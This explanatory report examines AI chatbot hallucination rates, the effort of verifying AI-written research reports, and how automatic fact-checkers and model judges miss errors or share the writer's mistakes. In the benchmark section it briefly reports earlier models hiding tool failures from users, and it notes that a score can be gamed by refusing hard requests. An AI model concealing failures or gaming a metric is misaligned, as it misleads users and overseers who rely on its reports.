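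Full Fact argues that independent bodies should test chatbots, because companies should not be "marking their own homework". Developers publish factuality results, but they often leave out details that readers need to interpret them.

OpenAI's figures for three successive models look very good. According to Aigazine, the company tested the models on thousands of prompts that imitated real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the answers for mistakes.

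| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The failure rates on HalluHard were much higher, with 36% to 53% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims failing in the three text fields, even with search. Everyday prompts are much easier, and OpenAI's figures count incorrect claims, whereas HalluHard also fails correct claims with bad citations. Errors that the grader misses also lower the measured rate.

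OpenAI reports a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that these figures changed twice around the launch. The first copies had the figures above, a copy from later that afternoon had 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol, and the original figures were back by the next evening.

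OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That is plausible, but when the rate is only 4.2%, a few points can halve or double it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the technical documentation gives hardly any details of the benchmark and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody can calculate a margin of error. A measured rate of 4.2% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 6.0% with 500 items, and about 3.6% to 4.8% with 5,000.

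The 4.2% may be how often Astra misstates its own capabilities, rather than how often it gets a date or a medical fact wrong. The announcement lists the benchmark with the tests of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The accompanying text describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. This may be the same test, since the two published rates differ by almost the same factor (12.2 / 4.2 = 2.9).

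OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, includes a test of factual accuracy based on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured how often the new response contained any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. It found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, but warns that the rates are much higher than in normal use because it chose difficult conversations. The description doesn't specify whether the models could search.

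This choice of conversations may also make the newer model look better than it is. If two models make errors equally often but on different questions, a test made up of questions the first got wrong will favor the second. If some of the reported errors were Sol's, this effect could explain part of Astra's advantage.

OpenAI also tested models on tasks that need web search when the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's final message failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra's. This is encouraging, given how often earlier models hid tool failures, but the test measures honesty about the tool and is only weak evidence of accuracy when the tool works.

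The announcement also includes two tests in which the models could use tools. BrowseComp consists of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many academic fields. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 57.2% |
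| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 63.6% |

On BrowseComp, these models failed on only 9% to 13% of questions that most people would struggle to answer. But the benchmark grades only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a correct answer even if the pages it cites don't mention it. A wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". OpenAI also reports the best score from any reasoning setting, and customers may use a different setting.

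Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on factual questions without web search, counting wrong answers separately from expressions of uncertainty. On the hard question set 100Q-Hard, the model was correct on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, according to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which leaves about 27% wrong. Such tests measure how much a model can recall and whether it expresses uncertainty when it can't, but not how accurately it reports a page it has just found.

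### The rates side by side

Each rate in this table applies to its own task and unit, so a lower rate in one row than in another does not mean the system is better. Dates show when the source published the result, except for AI Overviews, where the date is when Oumi collected the answers.

| System | Date | Task | Unit counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2025 | Prompts imitating ChatGPT conversations | Incorrect claims | 0.8% |
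| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2025 | Prompts imitating ChatGPT conversations | Responses with a major error | 5.8% |
| ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | October 2025 | News questions from 22 broadcasters | Answers that misrepresent the news | 45% |
| The same four assistants | October 2025 | DW's share of those questions | Answers with accuracy problems | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | February 2026 | HalluHard, all four fields | Claims that fail on reference or content (whole responses for programming) | 30.2% |
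| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | February 2026 | HalluHard, all four fields | As above | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | February 2026 | HalluHard, legal cases | Claims that fail on reference or content | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | February 2026 | HalluHard, legal cases | Claims that fail on reference or content | 35.6% |
| Google AI Overviews (Gemini 3) | Early 2026 | SimpleQA | Overviews with a wrong answer | 9% |
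| Google AI Overviews (Gemini 3) | Early 2026 | SimpleQA | Claims that the cited passages do not support | 33% |
| Google AI Overviews (Gemini 3) | Early 2026 | SimpleQA | Overviews with a wrong answer or an unsupported claim | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Internal hallucination benchmark | Not specified | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with web access | September 2026 | BrowseComp | Questions without a correct answer | 8.5% |
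| GPT-6 Astra with tools | September 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam | Questions without a correct answer | 42.8% |

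## Why people struggle to check these answers

Researchers measured most of the error rates above with judge models and paid annotators. Someone reading a research report usually has neither and has to find its mistakes alone.

### How long it takes

A report by a deep research agent can contain hundreds of checkable claims. Huang and colleagues found in *DeepFact* that a single hard one can take hours, because the evidence may lie in several technical papers. Most claims are quicker. For a report with 200 of them, the total is:

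200 × 5 minutes = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours

200 × 30 minutes = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours

Five minutes is about enough to open a page, find a figure and compare it with the sentence. Thirty minutes is enough to read part of a paper or redo a calculation. At these rates, checking the full text would take between two working days and two and a half weeks, though the system may have written it in minutes.

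Real checking seems to fall inside this range. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 hours to label 944 claims, or about 25 minutes a claim, including repeat visits. They give a breakdown for part of the work, in which the first pass took 65.5% of the time. If that share held throughout, a first pass took about 17 minutes a claim, so a first pass through a 200-claim report would take about 55 hours. At the roughly $30 an hour they paid, that would cost about $1,700. But they chose important and doubtful claims, and the average claim is probably faster to check.

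Spot-checking takes less time but can easily miss a few scattered errors.

The type of source also affects how hard an answer is to check. A reader can search a web page for a passage in seconds, but finding the same statement in a video may mean going through minutes or hours of it. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), which examines AI search that cites YouTube, concludes that users have almost no realistic chance of verifying such citations.

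### Evidence that the reader can't open, see or repeat

No single page supports some claims, such as Aldermoor's 15% growth, so a reader has to check several outputs and whether they fit together. General conclusions are even harder to check, because the evidence against one could be in any of the cited documents. In Singha Roy and colleagues' study of overstated conclusions, the open agent QUEST used one of the smallest pools of evidence, but each report still drew on roughly ten documents totaling 40,000 to 55,000 words. Reading them all at 240 words a minute takes three to four hours.

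Other evidence is not visible to the user, like the currencies missing from the Tarnbeck calculation. A database may require a subscription or a company login, and some products hide much of the agent's work, as Zhan and colleagues found with Grok.

Readers can't reliably repeat the original search by asking the question again, because the system may choose other queries or find other pages. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites a study by Hu and colleagues that found a 33% inconsistency rate in whether Google showed an AI Overview for the same query. When two answers differ, the reader still has to work out which is right, and even matching answers may rely on the same bad source.

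Web pages also change, so an accurate quotation can look wrong a few hours later. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, for example, changed around the launch. Scientific evidence can change too. Huang and colleagues found a claim in an older test set that ADHD drugs do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The cited 2011 study supports the claim, so a reader who checks only that study will accept it, but newer research with longer follow-up reports a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

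### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

Experts should check answers better than ordinary readers, but few people are expert in everything a report covers. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that people checked more slowly and less accurately when the material was even slightly outside their speciality. Their example is a researcher who trains language models by reinforcement learning and has to check a report on retrieval-augmented generation. Adding a second checker from a neighbouring speciality didn't help much, since that person often deferred to the first. Checkers also became less attentive over long sessions.

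For the main study, the researchers therefore made conditions as favourable as they could. They recruited PhD students in five fields, including public health and environmental engineering, who each had at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the area they would check. Each student wrote six research questions. Deep research agents from OpenAI and Google, along with an open one, wrote reports on these questions, and the student picked the three they felt most confident checking, one from each system. The study used 15 reports in all, which implies that only five students took part.

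The experts judged about 40 claims per report. The researchers chose claims that were important to the report's argument or that an automatic check had marked as doubtful, and hid 143 test claims with known answers among them. Of these, 120 were real sentences from the reports into which the researchers had put an error. They based the errors on mistakes they had seen research agents make:

| Type of error | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
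|---|---|---|
| Collecting sources | Credits one finding on antibiotic resistance to Guo and colleagues and another to Forsberg and colleagues | Swaps the two papers |
| Analysing evidence | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One in every 300 cells |
| Generalising | Persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores | Persistence was the primary factor |

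The method needs little expertise, because confirming that a change has made a sentence false is much easier than checking a sentence from scratch. The other 23 test claims were narrow statements with a citation, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person confirmed that the source supported them. So about four in five test claims were unsupported. The experts agreed with 99.3% of the answers when they later saw the test claims and how the researchers had made them.

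Working without a checking program, the experts judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim unread would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims contained inserted errors. The experts caught between 64 (53%) and 87 (73%) of these errors, depending on how many of the 23 supported claims they judged correctly, so they missed at least a quarter. They had good reason to try, since they knew that the work contained hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing. They also reported high confidence in their answers.

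The 60.8% is not an estimate of experts' accuracy on an ordinary report, in which far more of the claims are true. The share of errors they missed is more informative, but it comes from about five people and from errors designed to look plausible. Senior academics might not do better, since in the pilot they often paid less attention to fine details than PhD students did.

### Judging a dispute instead of checking from scratch

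Huang and colleagues then changed the task. A program checks every claim, and where its verdict differs from the existing label, it submits its evidence and reasoning. The expert compares this with the case for the existing label and keeps the verdict with the stronger case. The researchers call this Audit-then-Score because they score the program only after the experts have settled these disagreements.

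The experts did three rounds of this, each with a stronger program. The researchers told them that both the programs and their own labels contained mistakes, but not how good the programs were.

| Round | Program whose objections the experts judged | Claims needing expert work | Accuracy on the hidden test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
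| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | about 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

The gain is large, and at least on the test claims it means the experts' judgments became more correct, because the answers to those claims were fixed in advance. If the programs had more often persuaded the experts to accept errors than to correct them, accuracy would have fallen.

This does not explain why the experts changed their minds. The results of the first review round make it unlikely that they were accepting any fluent explanation from programs that happened to be right more often than not. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

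| Expert's first verdict | Program's verdict | Test claims | Expert right after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted the program's correction in 80% of the cases where it was right, and were misled in 17% of the cases where it was wrong. Those rates would be similar if a confident explanation were enough to persuade them. The experts also scored higher than the program, which was right on 72.7% of the claims, so they did more than copy it. Still, 4 of the 23 correct verdicts turned into wrong ones, which is a real drawback of asking for a program's help.

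Practice is harder to rule out, because no comparison group spent the same extra time without a program. The experts saw some claims up to four times, and the three review rounds together took about half as much time as the first pass, so some of the improvement may come from checking the claims again. The experts corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the program got wrong, but this is weak evidence against a practice effect. The procedure sends experts only the disagreements, so they had little reason to reopen those 16. For the same reason, it can't find an error that expert and program share.

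The 90.9% also doesn't guarantee that the labels are right for the other 478 claims, which have no known answer. A convincing but wrong argument could have become the official verdict on some of them. When the experts repeated the work about a month later, they agreed with their earlier labels 92.7% of the time, but they could see the programs' arguments again.

### The checking agent

DeepFact-Eval, the program in the last two rounds, works like a small research agent. It reads the whole report to understand a claim in context, writes up to five search queries and retrieves documents through Google. A cheaper model summarises the documents. The agent then checks each document for answers to specific questions, to recover details the summary left out. If there still isn't enough evidence, it searches once more before giving a verdict and its reasons.

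Huang and colleagues compared it with earlier checkers on the final labels. All of the checkers in this table used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | – |
| FIRE | 58.5% | – |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | $1.16 |

DeepFact-Eval beat FIRE, the best of the older fact-checking programs, by about 25 percentage points, and GPT-Researcher, a general research agent adapted for fact-checking, by 14. With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval scored 87.2%. At $1.16 a claim, it could check a 200-claim report for $232, much less than the experts would cost.

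The comparison is biased towards DeepFact-Eval, though. The experts read its verdicts and arguments, but not those of SAFE or FIRE, before settling the final labels, so any DeepFact-Eval verdict that convinced them was counted as correct.

Results on other test sets are less exposed to this problem. DeepFact-Eval matched the existing labels on 84.6% of scientific claims in SciFact and 82.0% of claims in Factcheck-Bench, but on only 55% of a sample from ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. The researchers argue that bad labels caused many of the disagreements. When experts re-examined 30 of the ExpertQA disputes without knowing which verdict was the program's, they agreed with the program in 28. After similar reviews, the researchers estimate its accuracy at 94.7% on SciFact and 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because nobody re-examined the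 claims where the program and the label gave the same verdict, and some of those verdicts may be wrong.

### What readers do with links

Few readers attempt this kind of checking. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey in nine countries in which 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. While 64% gave faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

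In a British survey by the polling company Ipsos, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Respondents were predicting their own behavior, and someone who clicks one link may still not check the answer. The survey was done for a publishers' association, whose members benefit from clicks.

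In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students were asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, but they rarely opened the references. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 12% for clicking on a reference and 22% for pointing the mouse at one. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but a larger experiment found similar behaviour. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and checked a citation in only 9.77% of the answers that had any.

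Ding's team also varied the citations. Some participants saw links to relevant pages, and others saw links picked at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, although relevant links increased trust more. Five links were no more convincing than one. Participants who checked a link trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they already doubted it.

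Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that invented references increased people's trust in AI text, and their willingness to share it, as much as valid ones did. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults text from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, such as gun control and vaccines. The random links in the smaller experiment may have been easier to spot, because a web address about an unrelated subject looks wrong at a glance, whereas an invented reference can look just like a real one.

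References significantly raised trust on only three of the nine subjects. They also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they encourage some checking as well as trust. Highlighting passages where the model had low confidence lowered trust, even when the display also marked high-confidence passages.

People's trust in an AI answer depends heavily on the source it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that in the Ipsos survey, more than 90% of people trusted an AI answer if they completely trusted the cited source, compared with about 10% if they completely distrusted it. Relying on the source's reputation is sensible if the source contains the claim. But a false attribution, like Meta AI's to *Le Point*, gives readers who respect the magazine more reason to believe the story.

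Some users check citations more often as they use a tool. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from Asta, a research assistant that shows the supporting excerpt when a user clicks on a citation. The rate of these clicks rose by 27% in relative terms between a user's first query and their fourth. Asta is a tool for researchers, so this result may not carry over to people who ask a general chatbot for a quick answer.

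### False references in professional work

Professionals also tend to assume that references are real. In *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of 30 academic reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 80.0% had never suspected a fake one in a submission. Researchers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) generally trusted citations until something looked wrong. An invented reference with a plausible title, journal and year doesn't look wrong to a reviewer.

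The consulting firm Deloitte has had this problem more than once. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, the firm's report to a Canadian province on the shortage of nurses and doctors cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. The firm did not catch the fake studies before delivery. Looking up the names would have falsely reassured a reviewer, because the researchers exist. The reviewer needed to search for each paper.

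In October 2026, Western Australia sought a refund from Deloitte over an AI-aided university report that contained fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Checking every reference would have exposed the fake ones, but finding the wrong sums required redoing the arithmetic, since a sum can be wrong even when all its figures are correctly cited.

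## How automatic fact-checkers work and what they miss

Few readers will check every reference and sum in a long report, so researchers and companies leave much of this work to automatic checkers. These are programs, usually built on language models, that judge whether claims are correct or supported. Many of the error rates in earlier sections come from such programs, so their mistakes affect those figures as well as individual answers.

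### The standard procedure

Suppose an answer reads, "Aldermoor had a strong year. Its revenue grew 15%, from $400 million to $460 million." Most checkers of long texts handle it in roughly the same way:

1. A model splits the text into claims and drops anything that evidence can't settle, such as "a strong year".
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, so "its revenue" becomes "Aldermoor's revenue in the year to June 2026".
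3. Software looks for evidence on each claim.
4. A model judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. The program adds up the verdicts, usually as the share of claims with support.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this approach popular with *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies of 183 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the average share of supported claims over the requests it answers. When people checked the claims, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. The measure ignores refusals and omissions, so a model can score well by refusing the hard requests or writing only a few safe sentences.

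The measure also assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia fit these assumptions reasonably well. An answer built from several tools often won't, since its sources may disagree and one wrong figure may matter more than ten correct ones.

Paying people to check the biographies cost about $4 each, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker that retrieved Wikipedia passages and asked a model whether each claim was true. They report an error below 2% in the overall score, though the best set-up differed between the models they tested. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a method using a small Llama model, but it rated 65.1% of the claims in its own biographies as true, compared with 58.3% for human checkers. The Llama method came to 58.7% because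 it accepted about as many false claims as it rejected true ones. A checker can therefore estimate a model's overall accuracy well without reliably showing a reader which sentences to distrust.

The next well-known method, SAFE (2024), searched Google instead of Wikipedia. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model writes a search query for each claim, reads the results, uses them to write another query, and gives a verdict after five rounds. SAFE uses only the short extracts on the results page, so it can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table further down the linked page, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. Newer checkers, such as Fan and colleagues' own, often read the full pages.

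### Supplied documents or a fresh search

Checkers differ most in where their evidence comes from. Some receive a document along with the claim and only compare the two. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim c as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to the given doc, c is true". Others search for evidence themselves, as SAFE does.

A checker that only compares a claim with its source document will pass a faithful summary of a false source. For example, if the document names Tokyo as the capital of France, the checker will accept the answer "Tokyo". *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) calls this a critical failure mode and argues that tests of AI answers should rate the sources as well as how closely the answers match them.

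The table shows what each kind can detect if it works perfectly.

| Problem in the answer | Checker that receives the tool outputs | Checker that searches the web |
|---|---|---|
| The database returned $400 million and the answer gives $440 million | Detects it | Detects it only if the figure is public |
| The database itself is wrong | Misses it | Detects it if a better source is public |
| The model added a true fact from memory | Flags it as unsupported | Can confirm it |
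| The calculation mixed dollars and euros | Detects it only by comparing the original outputs | Detects it only by redoing the calculation or finding a published growth rate |
| The answer leaves out an important finding | Misses it | Misses it |

The last row applies to any checker that starts from the claims in the answer, because an omission produces no claim to check.

An automatic fact-checker may search for sources but check only whether they support a claim. For example, Fan and colleagues' judge passes a false claim if the cited source contains the same error.

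Comparing a claim with a supplied document is easier than researching the claim independently. Si and colleagues tested checkers on 12 sets of claims with documents attached and scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, FaithLens, scored 86.4, GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, and MiniCheck, an earlier specialised model, scored 80.7. Checking 1,200 claims cost about $15 with GPT-5.2 and 10 cents with FaithLens. The agent in *DeepFact*, which did its own research, cost $1.16 per claim.

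Long documents are harder, especially when the evidence is spread out. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) describes a test called FinDVer, in which checking a claim requires finding and combining passages from several sections of a long financial report. When the test came out in 2024, the best models did far worse than human experts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that a model's accuracy depends both on having the evidence and on how it is organised in the model's input.

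### What gets lost along the way

Splitting a text into separate claims removes the relations between them, so a biography that merges two men into one can get a perfect FActScore, and a story with its events in the wrong order can pass the check.

The splitting model can also distort a claim, though this seems to be rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims split from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. Splitting therefore probably does most of its damage by losing the relations between claims, which can't be measured by checking each claim on its own.

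Some newer methods split the text less. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps each sentence whole and maps which of its people, things and dates are linked by a stated fact. If all the items are connected and no two are more than three links apart, a model judges the whole sentence at once. Otherwise, it checks each link separately, using the full sentence as context. If any link is contradicted, the sentence fails. If some links remain uncertain, the model turns them into new claims and searches again. This method had the best average score across the five models it was tested with. It checks one sentence at a time, so it can't detect when two true sentences are misleading together.

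Splitting claims may matter less when they are already short. In Si and colleagues' tests, splitting the claims further changed GPT-5.2's score from 86.1 to 85.9, and rewriting them to stand alone changed it to 86.0.

A claim that stands alone can also lack a date. "Olaf Scholz is Germany's chancellor" was true when some pages were written but became false when Friedrich Merz took over. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about political news, deals with this by giving its checker the user's question, the full answer and the date of the answer along with each claim.

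Missing evidence is harder to fix. A checker that searches the web can't open Aldermoor's record in a subscription database, so it may mark a correct $400 million as unsupported. Worse, it may find a news article that wrongly gives $430 million and mark the correct figure as false. Public sources have gaps too. Of 30 unsupported Perplexity claims that Min and colleagues examined, seven were missing from Wikipedia but would probably have been there if true, such as the claim that the actress Julia Faye had a role in the film *Cleopatra*. Their absence is reasonable grounds for doubt but doesn't prove them false.

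*Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a rule-based program that tried to trace each number reported in papers written by AI research agents to the agents' own records. People traced 19 of the 31 test claims that the program could not certify. A user who sees "not verified" next to a sentence may take it to mean "probably false", which would have been wrong for most of these claims.

### How well model judges agree with people

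Researchers usually validate a checker by comparing its verdicts with people's. Three recent comparisons show that the results depend heavily on the task. Kappa and alpha measure agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Task | Agreement between people | Judge compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' judge | Does the cited source support the claim? | 92.5% | 87.9% |
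| GPT-5.5 in *PremiseCheck* | Was a reviewer's mistake a factual one? | Kappa 0.70 | Kappa 0.76 and 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in *NewsBench* | Is a claim about political news true? | Alpha 0.39 | Macro-F1 0.69 |

An OpenAI model with its own web search agreed with people on 84.9% of the claims in the first row, slightly more than SAFE did. All the automatic judges agreed with people more often on whether a reference was real, in 94% to 98% of cases.

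*PremiseCheck* (2026) found that when classifying mistakes, GPT-5.5 agreed with each of two people slightly more than they agreed with each other. But the model was given an expert's written explanation of each mistake, so it didn't have to find any evidence.

The *NewsBench* checker did have to find evidence. The specialists it was compared with often disagreed among themselves, and much of their disagreement was about how strictly to read a claim. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two specialists who knew the same facts could still disagree about whether enough states have said so. Wilde and colleagues had senior experts settle these cases, so every claim has a label even if its wording is ambiguous.

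The published averages imply that this checker caught about 77% of the false claims in its test and wrongly flagged about 27% of the true ones. But some of these apparent errors were the experts' mistakes. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the checker had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the checker was right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, one answer stated that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some were still in force. Counting such cases, Wilde and colleagues consider about 85% of the checker's flags correct or defensible, though that is a generous standard for a reader who wants to know whether a sentence is true.

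Other tests have problems with labels too. Si and colleagues used a cleaned set of test claims because an earlier review had found 9.1% of the originals ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. That many doubtful labels could explain a difference of a few points between two checkers. When specialists in *DeepFact* checked claims in their own fields without help, they missed at least a quarter of the inserted errors, so a checker can agree with people and still be wrong.

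Two automatic checkers can also disagree. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, ran two on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search feature that summarises Reddit discussions. The first flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the second flagged 11.0%, but both flagged only 8.7%. The checkers agreed moderately (kappa = 0.42) when the evidence was a comment quoted in the answer, but barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.09) when it was material the answer didn't display. A researcher using only the first checker could therefore have reported an error rate about 2.6 times as high as a researcher using only the second.

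### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a fairly accurate checker can raise more false alarms than correct ones, because most claims in most answers are true. Take a report with 200 claims, 20 of them false, and a checker that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones:

- It catches 16 false claims (80% of 20) and misses 4.
- It wrongly flags 18 true claims (10% of 180).

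The checker raises 34 flags, and only 16 of them (47%) are right.

This checker is still useful. Only 4 of the 166 claims it leaves unflagged are false (2.4%), compared with 10% of the claims in the whole report. At five minutes per claim, a person could check the flagged claims in under three hours, while checking every claim would take about 17. But software that deleted every flagged sentence would remove more true claims than false ones.

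The fewer errors a report contains, the worse the flags become, even though the checker hasn't changed:

| False claims among the 200 | Caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 16 | 18 | 47% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 19.8 | 7% |

The first row resembles many test sets. The part of FinDVer that Elaraby and Maheswari used has 350 supported claims and 350 unsupported ones. They also used a set of real summaries, in which only 402 of 5,299 sentences (7.6%) were unsupported. A checker whose flags are nearly always right on a balanced test set may be wrong more often than right on summaries like these. As models improve and make fewer false claims, checkers need lower false-alarm rates to stay as useful. If 1% of claims are false and the checker catches 80% of them, most of its flags will be right only if it wrongly flags fewer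 than about 0.8% of true claims.

False alarms also distort published error rates. If p is the true share of false claims, s the share of false claims that the checker catches and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then:

measured error rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

In the example, that is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 17%, although the true rate is 10%. Researchers who know s and f can work backwards:

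p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%

But s and f have to be right for the answers being measured, and *NewsBench* shows that they can change a great deal from one set of claims to another. When Wilde and colleagues ran their checker on about 12,500 answers from four models, it marked as false only 0.85% of claims from GPT-5.5 and 4.3% from Claude Opus 4.7. A checker that wrongly flagged 27% of true claims would have flagged at least 27% of all claims. The claims in the validation test must have been much harder than ordinary ones, or selected in a way that made disagreement more likely.

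The checker's false-alarm rate on ordinary claims is therefore far below 27%, but nobody outside the project can tell the exact rate. If the checker wrongly flagged just 0.5% of true claims, false alarms would account for more than half of the 0.85% measured for GPT-5.5.

### When the checker shares the writer's mistake

The example above assumes that the checker misses 20% of false claims regardless of who wrote them. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the writer, it will miss more.

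*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions to measure how much their mistakes overlap. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random guessing would give 33%. Mistakes overlapped more between models from the same company. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even those built by different companies.

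Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved, particularly those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also gave models better than itself lower scores than they deserved. These judges relied on memory, so a checker that reads good evidence may share fewer mistakes with the models it grades.

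Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the damage. Suppose that one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and another accepts a share p₂, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, only 0.5% get past both. If the second model accepts only false claims that the first also accepts, 5% get past both, the same as with the second model alone. With a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written verdicts, 2.1% get past both, about four times the rate for independent errors.

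Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on fixed sets of statements. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The share would probably be much lower in an ordinary answer, because the method pairs each statement with its opposite, which makes half the claims false. But neither model had written the claims, and the researchers suspect that errors overlap more when one model checks another's text.

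Choosing a checker from another company, as is often advised, helped very little here. Gorbett and colleagues also trained small classifiers to tell true claims from false ones using the models' internal states. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more, so a more accurate checker from the same company may be safer than a less accurate one from another company.

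Adding more judges has similar limits. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is much the same as judging whether a source supports a claim. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

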